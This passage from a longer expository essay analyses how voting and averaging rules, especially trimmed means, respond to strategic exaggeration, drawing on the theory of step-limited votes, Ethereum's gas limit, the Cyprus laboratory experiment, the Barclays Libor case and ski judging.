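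A voter who knows she is last does best by voting honestly, but earlier voters can sometimes do better by overshooting. Suppose the figure is 50, the first voter may move it by up to 10, and the second by up to 5. The first wants 55 and knows that the second wants 20. If she moves it to 55, the second will pull it down to 50. If she moves it to 60, the second will pull it down to 55. This is ordinary exaggeration, but the step limit bounds it, and the voter has to know who comes next. When many people vote in random order, she can expect to gain little from it.

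Garg and colleagues tested the procedure on the US federal budget with more than 2,000 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers adjusted four items: defence, healthcare, income tax, and a combined item for transport, science and education. About 200 people took part in each of ten versions. In pilots, the first few voters moved the budget so far that later ones couldn't undo it. In the main experiment, Garg and colleagues therefore updated the budget with the average of every ten submissions and cut the step size only about every 60 submissions.

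With four items there are several ways to define a small step, and the choice strongly affected the results. When each item had its own limit, three groups each started from two different budgets, and all six runs quickly reached the same budget. That budget was close to the medians of the ideal figures that a separate set of workers had stated, except for healthcare. When the limit applied to the sum of all the changes, the same voters did not always reach the same budget from two starting points. When it applied to the sum of the squared changes, the three groups settled on two different budgets. The workers had no stake in the real budget, so the experiment tested whether the procedure gives a consistent answer, not whether it resists manipulation.

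A voter who sincerely holds an extreme view has exactly as much influence as anyone else on her side, so she loses any extra weight an average would have given her.

### Ethereum's gas limit

The blockchain Ethereum has run a vote of this kind for years. It votes on the gas limit, which is the most computing work, measured in units called gas, that one block of transactions may contain. Validators, who put down a deposit called a stake, take turns proposing blocks, and each proposer may change the limit by at most about 1/1024 of its current value. *EIP-8261* (Busa, 2026), a proposal on how operators should choose their settings, confirms that this rule still applies, along with a minimum gas limit of 5,000.

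Each proposer has a target and steps towards it, so the limit drifts to the point where proposers with about half the stake want it higher. In July 2025, when the limit was 36 million, FXStreet (2025) quoted Ethereum's co-creator Vitalik Buterin as saying that almost exactly half of the stake was voting for an increase. The limit then rose to 45 million, which did not require a protocol upgrade (The Block, *Ethereum hits 45 million block gas limit in latest scaling move*). That rise takes about 230 upward steps in a row, or about 2,300 blocks if 55 per cent of proposers push up and 45 per cent push down. The limit rose again, to 60 million, ahead of the Fusaka upgrade in late 2025 (The Block, *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M*).

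A proposer gains very little by overstating her target. If the limit is 45 million, a proposer who wants 50 million pushes it up just as hard as one who wants 200 million. If the first proposer pretends to want 200 million, she will still be pushing the limit up after it has passed the 50 million she wants.

The rule restricts how fast the limit can change, but not how far. A thousand upward steps in a row would multiply the limit by about 2.65. Many operators also never choose a target, so their software's default becomes their vote. When developers ship a higher default, operators who update early start pushing the limit up before the network has agreed that the new value is safe. Busa's proposal would tie each new default to a set date and have the software warn operators who choose a higher target. An earlier draft made the default a binding maximum, but the current one lets proposers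 choose.

### A bound on each voter's pull

The limits so far restrict what a voter does, but *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) restricts a voter's effect on the outcome. Removing any one voter's report may change the outcome by at most a chosen amount B, so ten dishonest voters can shift it by at most 10B. Neither the average nor the median meets this condition. If only one person has scored a video, both equal that person's score, and this will happen often on a platform with more videos than honest reviewers.

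Their remedy adds a pull towards a default value. If z is the distance of the outcome from the default, and reports are measured the same way, the rule chooses the z that minimises

z²/(2B) + the sum of the distances between z and each report.

Every voter pulls the outcome towards her report with the same force, however far away the report is. The default pulls back with a force that grows with the outcome's distance from it. The outcome settles where that distance equals B times the difference between the number of reports above it and the number below it, unless it stops at someone's report on the way.

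Suppose the default is last year's grant of £60 and B is £5. If a lone voter reports £1,000, the result is £65. If three voters all report £100, the result is £75, and at least eight must report £100 for it to reach £100. In the council of eleven, if ten members report £100 and one reports £1,000, the result is £100.

When voters choose a single number and have single-peaked preferences, they have no reason to exaggerate under this rule. If a voter finds the outcome too low, her honest report already pulls it up, and a higher report would not raise it further. She can change the outcome only by reporting a number below it, which would lower it. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether their full system, which also rescales the scores of harsh and generous reviewers, is strategy-proof.

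The limit disadvantages small groups, including honest ones. Three people who agree on £100 don't get it, because their reports could equally have come from three troublemakers. A smaller B gives more protection but requires more voters to overcome the default.

Allouah and colleagues also offer a version that equals the plain average once enough people vote. It finds a centre by the method above, then moves any report beyond a certain distance from the centre back to that distance, which grows with the number of voters. If all reports lie within £50 of the default and B is £5, the result equals the plain average once 80 people have voted. No single voter can move the result by more than B, but voters can again gain by exaggerating within that limit, as they can under any average.

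### Paying for larger moves

All these limits treat a voter who cares deeply the same as one who hardly cares. Around 1980, the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed letting voters have more influence on some questions in exchange for less on others. Each voter gets the same number of points to spread over several public decisions, and her influence on each is the square root of the points she spends on it. An influence of 3 therefore takes 9 points, and an influence of 4 takes 16.

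The square root keeps voters from putting all their points on one question. Suppose a voter has 25 points and cares twice as much about each pound of the schools budget as about each pound for roads. If each unit of push took one point, she would put all 25 on schools. When a push takes its square in points, each extra unit takes more points than the last, and she does best to put 20 points on schools and 5 on roads. Her pushes are then about 4.5 and 2.2, which matches the two-to-one ratio of how much she cares. One version of the budget experiment limited the sum of squared changes in this way, and Garg and colleagues point out that a single step of it closely resembles quadratic voting, the modern name for schemes that use this squared rule. Different groups settled on different budgets in that version.

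The scheme doesn't help a group that has only one number to set. Each voter spends all her points on that number, so everyone pushes equally hard and the outcome is the median again. To measure how strongly voters feel about a single number, the points would have to carry over to later votes or cost real money, and if they cost money, richer voters could push harder.

When a group votes on several numbers, a voter with a sincere extreme view can push hard on one number, but she has less influence on the others. The main incentive that remains is to split a push among several voters. One voter uses 100 points to push by 10, while two voters who each push by 5 use 50 points in total. Members who trade support across questions therefore get more influence for their points than members who act alone, and so does anyone who manages to register twice.

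## Drop the extreme reports: trimmed means in theory and in the laboratory

A trimmed mean drops a set number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end gives the Olympic mean, named for its use in sports such as figure skating. Dropping all but the middle report gives the median, so trimmed means range from the average to the median.

Many people who use the Olympic mean believe that a voter can't gain from a report the rule will throw away. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement on Monetary Policy* (2012), Libor and Euribor, two benchmark interest rates averaged from banks' own estimates, are trimmed to limit each contributor's influence. A 2013 consultation report by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, claims only that trimming reduces the incentive to manipulate a benchmark "by large amounts". Louis and colleagues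 worked out what voters who understand a trimmed mean would do, then watched students use one.

### A dropped report still has an effect

Suppose five voters have peaks of .05, .15, .25, .65 and .85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rule drops the lowest and highest reports. If everyone is honest, the rule averages .15, .25 and .65, and the outcome is .35.

The voter at .85 can't raise the outcome, because hers is already the top report and the rule drops it whether she writes .85 or 1. The voter at .65 can raise it by reporting 1. The rule then drops her 1 and counts the .85 it would otherwise have dropped, so it averages .15, .25 and .85, and the outcome rises to .42. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, describe the same trick for a judge with a favourite competitor, whose top score is dropped while another judge's high score stays in.

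She can gain at most the gap between her honest report and the next one up, divided by the number of reports counted. Here that is .20/3, or about .07, almost exactly what the same lie would gain her under the plain average. If the other four reports were close to hers, she could gain very little. So IOSCO is right about a single voter who lies while the rest stay honest, but the other voters then have reasons to respond.

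| Round | Reports | Reports counted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | .05, .15, .25, .65, .85 | .15, .25, .65 | .35 |
| First replies | .05, 0, 0, 1, .85 | 0, .05, .85 | .30 |
| Second replies | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | .33 |

(Several replies are often equally good, so the table uses the most extreme, but it keeps a voter's report unchanged if she can't gain by changing it.) The voters at .05 and .85 had no reason to exaggerate at first. Once their neighbours report more extreme numbers than they do, they have a reason, because the rule now counts what they report.

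After the second replies, nobody can do better by changing their report. The voter at .05 still benefits from reporting 0 because there are three zeros and the rule drops only one. If she went back to .05, the rule would drop one of the other zeros and count her .05, and the outcome would rise from .33 to .35.

### The outcome when everyone exaggerates

Suppose there are n voters, an odd number, and the rule drops w reports at each end. Louis and colleagues proved that the outcome in strong equilibrium is always the median of the n peaks and the n − 1 points

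(j − w)/(n − 2w), for j = 1, 2, ..., n − 1,

where any point below 0 counts as 0 and any point above 1 counts as 1.

These points are found the same way as those for the average. If j voters report 1 and the rest report 0, the rule drops w of the ones and w of the zeros. That leaves j − w ones among n − 2w reports, so the result is (j − w)/(n − 2w). If j is w or less, the rule drops all the ones and the result is 0. With w = 0, the formula gives the evenly spaced points for the plain average.

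| Rule for five voters | Added points | Reports in equilibrium | Outcome | Outcome if all are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (w = 0) | .20, .40, .60, .80 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | .40 | .39 |
| One dropped at each end (w = 1) | 0, .33, .67, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | .33 | .35 |
| Median (w = 2) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, .25, 1, 1 | .25 | .25 |

For w = 1, the peaks and added points in order are 0, .05, .15, .25, .33, .65, .67, .85 and 1, and the fifth of the nine is .33.

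Unless the rule drops everything but the median report, voters go to the ends of the scale just as they do under the plain average. Dropping one report at each end therefore doesn't change what these five voters report. Under the median rule, the four outer voters could equally well report their peaks instead of the extremes shown in the table, since the outcome would be .25 either way.

### Why ordinary equilibrium predicts so little

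Louis and colleagues had to use strong equilibrium because any outcome can be a Nash equilibrium once the rule drops at least one report at each end. With five reports of .70, no one can change the result alone, because the rule drops the report of anyone who switches to another figure. The council's three reports of 70 had the same effect under the median rule. The same is true of any figure from 0 to 1.

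Suppose all five voters report .70. If the voters with peaks at .15 and .25 both switch to 0, the rule averages 0, .70 and .70, and the outcome falls to .47, which both of them prefer. The five reports of .70 are therefore not a strong equilibrium. Each set of peaks has exactly one strong equilibrium outcome.

Strong equilibrium is usually criticized for allowing any group to make any deal, including deals that some members would then break. Louis and colleagues answer that, by a result of Yamamura's, the equilibria are the same if we count only deals that no smaller group within them would want to break. This still assumes that voters can coordinate. In a committee that votes once by sealed ballot, with no talk beforehand, a figure that everybody expects, such as last year's, could survive because nobody can move it alone.

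### Why more trimming helps the larger camp

When nearly everyone reports 0 or 1, trimming removes equal numbers of zeros and ones, so the smaller group always loses a larger share of its reports. With three zeros and two ones, the ones make up 40 per cent of the reports. Dropping one of each reduces the ones to a third, and dropping two of each leaves only a zero.

The outcome therefore moves towards the larger camp's end of the scale. It stops at the peak of a voter who wants it to go no further, and it can't pass the median peak, because a majority would then want it to come back. In the example it moves from .33 towards 0 until it reaches .25, where the middle voter changes her report to hold it. Louis and colleagues prove in general that as trimming increases, the outcome never moves away from the median peak and never moves closer to the middle of the scale.

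Honest reports don't follow this pattern. With peaks of 0, 0, .30, .36 and 1, honest voters get .33 from the average, .22 with one report dropped at each end and .30 from the median. If they exaggerate, they get .36, .33 and .30, in the same order. A designer who tests a trimmed mean on honest figures, or on old ballots from a system where nobody had a reason to exaggerate, can get the direction of its effect wrong.

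For a large group, let t be the share of reports that the rule drops at each end. The formula then becomes

x = (the share of voters with peaks above x − t)/(1 − 2t),

again held between 0 and 1. The table applies it to a group with many low peaks, whose numbers fall at a steady rate to none at 1.

| Share dropped at each end | Everyone honest | Everyone exaggerating |
|---|---|---|
| None (average) | .33 | .38 |
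| 10 per cent | .31 | .37 |
| 25 per cent | .30 | .35 |
| 40 per cent | .29 | .32 |
| All but the middle (median) | .29 | .29 |

Dropping a tenth at each end discards a fifth of all reports and moves the exaggerated outcome by only about .01. Dropping a third at each end would give .33, exactly the honest average, but that is a coincidence of this distribution. The right share to drop depends on the peaks, which the designer can't see.

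With trimming, the result also still depends on where the scale ends. On a scale from 0 to 100, voters with peaks of 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 end up at 33 when the rule drops one report at each end. If the scale runs to 200, they end up at 65, because the voter at 65 reports 195, the voter at 85 reports 200 and the others report 0, so the rule averages 0, 0 and 195. The median is 25 on both scales. If the top of the scale is high enough, the plain average gives the voter with the highest peak exactly what she wants, and dropping one report at each end does the same for the voter with the second-highest peak.

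### Who gains and who loses

The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), adds that when voters exaggerate, trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the payoff of the worst-off voter.

The five voters show both effects if we measure each voter's loss as the distance between the outcome and her peak. The average loss is .29 under the plain average, .28 with one report dropped at each end and .26 under the median. The voter at .85 is the worst off under all three rules, and her loss rises from .45 to .52 to .60. Average loss falls because each step towards the median peak brings the outcome closer to more than half the voters. The worst-off voter usually loses more because she sits near the far end of the scale and trimming moves the outcome away from the middle.

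That second effect depends on some voter having a peak there. With peaks of .55, .60, .65, .70 and .95, dropping one report at each end moves the outcome from .60 to .65, which helps the worst-off voter, whose peak is .95. If a group's peaks all lie on one side of the middle, trimming may be better for its outliers than averaging.

### The experiment in Cyprus

Louis and colleagues tested the theory on 135 students at the University of Cyprus. Forty-five used the average, 45 the trimmed mean with one report dropped at each end, and 45 the median. They played about 80 rounds on the scale from 1 to 100, in new groups of five each round. In each round, a student earned 100 points minus the distance between the outcome and their peak. Ten randomly chosen rounds counted for money, at €1 for every 80 points.

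Everyone's screen showed the five peaks, the votes as students entered and changed them, and the outcome those votes would produce. Voting closed at an unannounced moment between 21 and 25 seconds after it opened, so it was risky to wait until the last second to change a vote.

| Average distance of the outcome from | Average | One dropped at each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median peak | 16.95 | 13.26 | 2.30 |
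| The middle of the scale | 15.63 | 20.28 | 31.05 |
| The strong-equilibrium prediction | 4.63 | 6.30 | 2.30 |
| The honest average of the five peaks | 8.45 | 8.21 | 11.24 |

As the theory predicts, more trimming moved the outcome closer to the median peak and further from the middle. Dropping one report at each end didn't bring the outcome noticeably closer to the honest average, which many people would hope to recover by trimming, and using the median moved it further away. Under the two averaging rules, the outcome was roughly a weighted average of the equilibrium prediction (77 per cent) and the outcome of honest voting (23 per cent).

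The gaps between the rules are larger than a typical committee would see. When the median peak is near the middle of the scale, the predicted outcome is much the same under all three rules, so Louis and colleagues picked 240 sets of peaks for which at least two of the rules would give different outcomes.

Most votes under both averaging rules were at the ends of the scale. The average distance between a student's vote and her peak was 20.3 points under the plain average and 19.5 with trimming, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But trimming slightly reduced the distance for students with the highest and lowest peaks in their groups, from 18.7 to 16.8. That fits the example above, where the outermost voters had no reason to exaggerate until others overtook them. According to the published version, this extra honesty wasn't enough to cancel the predicted effects on average and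 minimum payoffs.

Under the median, votes were on average 12.5 points from the voters' peaks, but this varied widely between voters. The middle voter, whose vote settled the outcome, was within 2.8 points of her peak on average. The outermost voters were 18.6 points away, about as far as under the plain average. They could hardly ever change the outcome in their favour, so almost any vote served them equally well. The outer votes in a median ballot are therefore not reliable evidence of sincere opinions.

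I expect less exaggeration in most real committees. This design made it unusually easy to exaggerate because the peaks were public, the votes were visible and there were 80 rounds to learn in.

 

Krumer and colleagues raise two further doubts. They quote the game theorist Robert Aumann's objection that laboratory payoffs are small and the decisions unfamiliar. They also point out that a judge may care about looking unbiased, and having a score visibly thrown out looks bad. The students in Cyprus didn't know who was in their group, so they had no reputation to protect. Where scores are public, theory alone doesn't establish whether concern for reputation outweighs favouritism. In the ski competitions they studied, judges favoured their compatriots less after trimming came in.

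### When only some voters exaggerate

Trimming does much better when most voters are honest. Suppose 20 panel members score a proposal. The honest ones all give it 50, and the rest, who want it to win, give it 100. The trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest scores. Two exaggerators would raise the plain average to 55 but leave the trimmed mean at 50. Five would raise the average to 62.5 and the trimmed mean to 59.4. With ten, both are 75, and with more than ten, the trimmed mean is higher than the average.

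If no more than w voters misreport, every report that the rule counts lies within the range of the honest ones. To see why, suppose the rule counted a false report higher than every honest one. The w reports it dropped from the top would be at least as high, so they would be false too, making at least w + 1 false reports.

With more exaggerators than that, the trimmed mean can move further than the plain average, because each counted report has a weight of 1/(n − 2w) instead of 1/n. In the group of five, if only the voters at .65 and .85 exaggerate, the plain average rises by .10, but the trimmed mean rises by .12, from .35 to .47.

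Hurley and Lior (2002) simulated a decision in which only some members of a group voted strategically, and found that trimmed means compared favourably with other ways of combining the votes. But the members ranked the options instead of naming a figure, and the simulation covered one decision, so it only loosely supports trimming a vote on a number.

Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, get a sharper result for a panel in which honest experts each report "high" or "low" according to their evidence, while up to k corrupt experts know the truth, see the others' reports and collude. The designer doesn't know who is corrupt or which way they want to push the result. The aim is a rule that, in the worst case, comes as close as possible to the performance of an observer who sees only the honest reports and knows how they relate to each other.

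If the harm from an error is proportional to its size, the best rule is to drop the k highest and k lowest reports and average the rest. With no corrupt experts, this is the plain average. The rule is best only while the share of corrupt experts stays below a limit, which approaches one half when honest experts are nearly always right and shrinks when their evidence is weak. Above the limit, the best rule is to ignore the reports and give a fixed answer. Choosing the wrong k makes the outcome worse, roughly in proportion to how far off k is.

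In this model, honest experts stay honest whatever the rule is. This assumption may be reasonable for instruments, or for outside referees with no stake in the result, but not for a council split between people who want more and people who want less.

### Deciding how much to trim

A designer can start by counting the members who might push the result in the same direction. If they are few and the others have no stake in the number, it makes sense to drop at least that many reports at each end. Trimming also drops extreme reports caused by typing errors, such as a misplaced decimal point. If two members of a panel of five might push together, the panel has to drop two reports at each end, which leaves only the median.

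If most members have a stake, light trimming is a poor compromise because it discards information and leaves nearly everyone with the same reason to exaggerate. The designer then has to choose between the median and an average on a scale whose ends the group can accept. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, give an argument for the median that doesn't depend on strategic voting. They consider rules that never choose an option if a majority might prefer another, and that ignore changes in the most extreme peaks. Among rules that never choose an option everyone likes less than some other, only the median meets both conditions. Their options are ordered but have no distances between them, so the rules they compare don't include averages.

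A jury can also drop a person instead of a score. Franaszek and Lewandowski, in *Consensus Seeking*, study juries that rank several candidates and award points by rank. Excluding the juror whose scores are furthest from the mean gives every juror a reason to stay close to it, which is likely to reduce manipulation when the jurors mostly agree. But the excluded juror may be an honest one who noticed something the others missed.

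Some groups shouldn't trim at all. Louis and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants a moderate outcome may do best to keep every report, since trimming moves the outcome away from the middle once people exaggerate. The case against trimming is stronger still when the extreme reports come from a minority with a fair claim. In the town that divides its budget between two kinds of school, the average gives the minority's schools 40 per cent. Dropping a tenth of the reports at each end reduces that to 37.5 per cent, and dropping a quarter reduces it to 30. Dropping 40 per cent at each end leaves the minority's schools with nothing, although every resident reported honestly.

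## See how trimmed means work in practice: Libor and ski judging

Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a trimmed mean on which a great deal of money depended. Every working day, each bank on a panel of large banks reported the interest rate at which it could borrow from other banks. The administrator dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the reports and averaged the rest. Until February 2011, sixteen banks reported for US dollars, so the average used the middle eight. Euribor, the equivalent rate for euros, had a panel of about forty banks and dropped 15 per cent of the reports at each end.

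Borrowers, lenders and traders wrote these rates into their contracts, so the day's figure determined what they owed one another. *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting* (Bonaldi, 2023) cites an estimate that contracts worth about $400 trillion were tied to Libor in mid-2018.

### What a bank could gain

A bank had two reasons to misreport, and the first was its own contracts. A bank due to receive payments linked to Libor gained when the rate rose, and a bank due to make them gained when it fell. According to *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012), Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it would make or lose €68 million for each basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) that Libor or Euribor moved.

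The second reason was reputation. The administrator published each bank's report under its name, and a high figure suggested that other banks saw that bank as a risky borrower.

Libor also differed from a council vote because each bank was supposed to report a fact, its own borrowing cost, whereas a councillor reports the budget she wants. A bank with a low borrowing cost could still want a high rate.

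### How one bank moves a trimmed mean

Eisl and colleagues show the effect with the three-month Australian dollar rate for 29 June 2012, when seven banks reported and the rule dropped the highest and lowest reports.

| | Reports in order (per cent) | Average of the middle five |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reports | 3.90, 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02, 4.03 | 4.004 |
| Lowest bank reports 4.03 instead | 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02, 4.03, 4.03 | 4.012 |

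The rule discards this bank's figure both when it is the lowest and when it is the highest. But when the bank moves from lowest to highest, 3.99 drops out of the average and 4.03 comes in, which raises the rate by 0.04/5, or 0.8 basis points. A plain average of the same seven reports would have risen by 1.9 basis points.

The median would also have risen, from 4.00 to 4.01, slightly more than the trimmed mean. A bank that has a borrowing cost of 3.90 and profits from a high rate gains from this rise. The median is strategy-proof only when people report the outcome they want, and here the banks are reporting facts in which they have a stake.

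Eisl and colleagues repeated the exercise for nearly 1,900 days from January 2005 to June 2012. For each day, they raised the lowest one, two or three reports to match the highest and recalculated the rate. The table gives the average change in basis points and the panel sizes at the end of the period.

| Rule | Banks that switch | Australian dollar Libor (7 banks) | US dollar Libor (18 banks) | Euribor (43 banks) |
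|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 1.46 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | 1.13 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Median | 1 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Plain average | 3 | 3.28 | 1.88 | 0.97 |
| Trimmed mean | 3 | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.54 |
| Median | 3 | 3.82 | 1.14 | 0.27 |

Panel size matters at least as much as the rule. A single bank could move the rate set by the small Australian panel more than six times as far as it could move Euribor.

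Eisl and colleagues conclude that a median would reduce the effect of manipulation by about a third compared with the trimmed mean. In their table, the reduction for a single bank ranges from 13 per cent in the smallest panel to about half in the largest. When three banks act together in the Australian panel, the order of the rules reverses and the median does worst. If the three lowest of seven banks all move their reports to the top, the median becomes the highest of the original reports. Eisl and colleagues also tried drawing one of the middle reports at random, which left the average effect about the same as under the trimmed mean but made it less predictable. The published version, *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2017), also found that other ways of setting the rate could significantly reduce the effect of manipulation.

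These figures measure how far banks could have moved the rate by switching their reports from one end to the other, which is close to the most they could do. The possible effect also grew as the reports spread apart. Three banks could have moved the US dollar rate by an average of only 0.16 basis points before July 2007, but by 2.15 afterwards, during the financial crisis.

### What the Barclays orders documented

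On 27 June 2012 Barclays settled, paying £59.5 million to the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator; $160 million to the US Justice Department; and $200 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator (CFTC 2012). UBS settled for $1.5 billion that December. By May 2015 the banks involved had paid more than $9 billion.

The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012) describes how traders at Barclays asked the staff who submitted the bank's figures to make them high or low. It records at least 173 requests about US dollar Libor between January 2005 and May 2009, at least 58 about Euribor and at least 26 about yen Libor. At least fourteen traders made these requests, and they discussed them openly at their desks.

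Some of these traders understood that a dropped report still moves a trimmed mean. Two of them said they wanted Barclays "kicked out" of the average.

One of the two wrote on Friday 10 March 2006 that his desk had about $80 billion of contracts depending on Monday's three-month rate. One basis point on that amount over three months is $2 million. On Monday the submitter replied, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90 per cent instead of 4.91.

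In theory and in laboratory experiments, voters under a trimmed mean report the ends of the scale because they face no penalty for exaggerating. The false Libor report was off by only one basis point, since a bank that reported 2 per cent when everyone else reported 5 would have had to explain itself. One submitter told the FSA that he shifted the figures by a basis point or two to meet requests, and thought Barclays could still have borrowed at the rates he gave.

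The FSA compared 111 of the dollar requests with what Barclays then reported. About 70 per cent of the reports were consistent with the request, 14 per cent were not, and the rest were unclear. For 42 Euribor requests, 86 per cent were consistent. These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how often a report would have matched by chance, but the submitters' replies leave little doubt that they tried to help.

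Barclays traders also made at least 63 requests to traders outside the bank, most of them about Euribor. The most elaborate plan was for 19 March 2007, when that day's rate would set the payout on a large batch of futures contracts. A Barclays trader built up a position that would gain from a low three-month Euribor, then asked his own bank's submitter and traders at three other panel banks for low reports. Afterwards he told one of them that "the trick is you must not do this alone". The panel had more than forty banks, so one bank's report could have only a small effect on the average.

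Banks can collude only if they want the rate to move the same way, and on any given day some want it up and others want it down. Boot, Klein and Schinkel (2017), in *Collusive Benchmark Rates Fixing*, model how a cartel could overcome this. Its members tell each other in advance which way the rate will go, and each adjusts its contracts to profit from the move. A group that relies on its members' opposed interests to protect a trimmed mean from manipulation should therefore check whether members can change those interests before the vote.

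The FSA found a risk of manipulation, and the CFTC charged Barclays with attempted manipulation and false reporting, so neither regulator had to establish how far the published rates had moved.

### The second motive did more damage

In September 2007, early in the financial crisis, journalists noticed that Barclays was reporting higher rates than other banks and asked whether it was in trouble. Managers then told the submitters to keep closer to the other banks and not to stick the bank's "head above the parapet", a phrase that appears in both regulators' accounts.

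On 29 November 2007 a Barclays submitter planned to report 5.50 per cent for one-month dollars, when the offer the bank could see in the market was 5.60. Managers overruled him on a conference call because his figure would have been 20 basis points above the next highest bank's, and Barclays reported 5.30. The understatement was many times larger than the one or two basis points that the submitter mentioned above gave the traders.

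Trimming does not protect against this motive. A bank that wants to look healthy cares about its own published figure, whether or not it enters the average. From September 2007 to December 2008, Barclays' three-month dollar report was among the four highest, or tied with one of them, 89 per cent of the time, so the rule usually dropped it. On those days its false reports had little effect on the rate. But submitters at Barclays believed that other banks were understating their borrowing costs by even more. If most of a panel reports too low, the middle reports are false too, and trimming the ends can't correct them.

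In Bonaldi's model, a bank gains from moving the rate in its favour and from looking safer than other banks, and loses more the further its report is from the truth. He used the pattern of the reports to estimate the size of each effect. He found that the published dollar rate was on average at least 22 basis points too low between the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008 and the end of that year. For most banks, the wish to look creditworthy explained most of the misreporting, and trading positions accounted for a few basis points.

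Bonaldi found an average distortion of only about 0.6 basis points in the two years before September 2007, when Barclays traders were at times sending requests almost daily. This doesn't contradict the regulators, because the traders wanted high rates on some days and low rates on others, which largely cancel out in a two-year average, and even three banks together could hardly move the dollar rate then. A shift of 0.16 basis points is too small to see in the published figure, but on $80 billion for three months it is worth $320,000.

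The estimates depend on assumptions, chiefly that no bank in the panel had persistently higher costs than the others. Bonaldi dropped that assumption in a second version, which needed outside measures of borrowing costs, and again found that reputation was the main motive in most periods.

Bonaldi also simulated two remedies for the months after Lehman's collapse, when the distortion in his baseline was about 21 basis points. Making misreporting ten times as costly reduced it to 2, and removing the reputation motive reduced it to 1.

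### How Libor ended

From April 2013 the administrator waited three months to publish each bank's report, which made it less useful as a signal of the bank's current health. In March 2021 the British authorities announced that US dollar Libor would stop on 30 June 2023. Its American replacement, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, is calculated from a large volume of overnight loans backed by US government debt, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

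Euribor is still in use and is still a trimmed mean. Its panel has shrunk to 18 banks, and each bank's contribution is now a weighted average of its own eligible transactions. A bank could still push the figure up by borrowing at an inflated rate, but it would have to pay that rate, whereas submitting a false number used to cost it nothing unless somebody noticed.

### Ski judging before and after trimming

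Libor used trimming throughout the period of the scandal, so we can't tell from its history whether trimming makes people report more honestly. Krumer and colleagues found a sport that switched to trimming, freeski halfpipe. Skiers perform tricks down a channel of snow, and each judge gives a run one overall score from 0 to 100. Before the 2018/19 season, five judges scored each run, and the result was the plain average of their scores. From that season on, six judges (occasionally seven) scored each run, and the result was the average after dropping the highest and lowest scores.

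Judges on a panel must come from different countries, but sometimes one of them shares the skier's nationality and may be tempted to favor that skier. Researchers have documented this bias in ski jumping, gymnastics, diving, figure skating and dressage. Ski jumping also drops extreme scores, so trimming doesn't eliminate national bias.

Krumer and colleagues collected 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs in World Cups, World Championships and Olympic Games from 2012/13 to 2023/24. They compared the score from a judge of the athlete's own country with the other judges' scores for the same run, and allowed for judges who were generally strict or lenient in a given season.

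| | Before trimming | With trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Extra points from a compatriot judge | 0.365 | 0.125 |
| Men's events: compatriot gives the top score | 28.1% (20% expected) | 19.4% (16.7% expected) |
| Women's events: compatriot gives the top score | 27.9% (20% expected) | 21.2% (16.7% expected) |

With unbiased judges, the expected shares would be one in five and then one in six. The bias was never large. An extra 0.365 points from one judge in five raises the skier's result by about 0.07, which matters only in a close contest.

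The bias was 0.24 lower with trimming, but this difference has a standard error of 0.168, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise in bias to a fall larger than the whole original bias. It is therefore unclear whether the bias fell, even though it was too large to put down to chance before trimming and the remaining 0.125 could be chance. The subgroup results are also inconclusive. In men's finals the bias fell from 0.635 to 0.105, which is statistically significant, but in women's finals it hardly changed, from 0.477 to 0.468.

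The larger panel explains little of the change. The bias is the gap between the compatriot's score and the average of the other judges' scores. Adding a sixth judge can shrink that gap by at most a fifth, from 0.365 to 0.292, and only if the new judge gives exactly the compatriot's score.

Other changes are harder to rule out. From about the 2019/20 season, software alerted the head judge when scores for a run were far apart. Krumer and colleagues note that judges' scores for the same run didn't become more alike overall after the alerts began, but the alerts could still have restrained the few judges with a reason to favour someone. A general decline in national bias over the decade would also look like an effect of trimming. Snowboard halfpipe, which has always used trimmed scores, could be used to check for this.

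My reading is that trimming probably reduced favouritism somewhat, and that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Why judges might respond when students didn't

Trimming doesn't remove a judge's power to help a compatriot, because a dropped top score still keeps another high score in the average. But the official results mark the dropped scores, so anyone can see who gave them. Judges are licensed and need the federation to appoint them again, and a judge whose scores for compatriots are regularly dropped as the highest may have to explain them. Trimming barely changed the votes of the students in Cyprus, who, unlike the judges, had no reputation to protect.

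A second difference is that the judges are supposed to be measuring the same thing. If five of them think a run is worth about 90, a 94 looks like an error or a favour. The experimenters gave each student a different preferred number, so a student who voted 1 or 100 was playing the game as designed.

Or the judges may have believed that a dropped report has no effect, a common misconception that Eisl and colleagues also found among followers of Libor. The students had about 80 rounds to learn otherwise. If misunderstanding is the reason, the benefit of trimming may fade as judges learn how it works. The freeski data fit both this explanation and the one based on reputation.

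Concern for reputation encourages honest reports only if honesty makes the reporter look good. Publishing names with scores probably restrained ski judges, because a score describes the skier and an outlying one reflects badly on the judge. But a Libor report described the bank that submitted it, so publishing names gave banks a reason to lie, because an honest high figure would make them look bad.

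Keeping each bank's report anonymous would remove the motive to misreport to protect its reputation, but would make it easier to misreport for trading profits without being caught (Youle 2014, *Essays on Libor Manipulation*).

### Looking for exaggeration in the records

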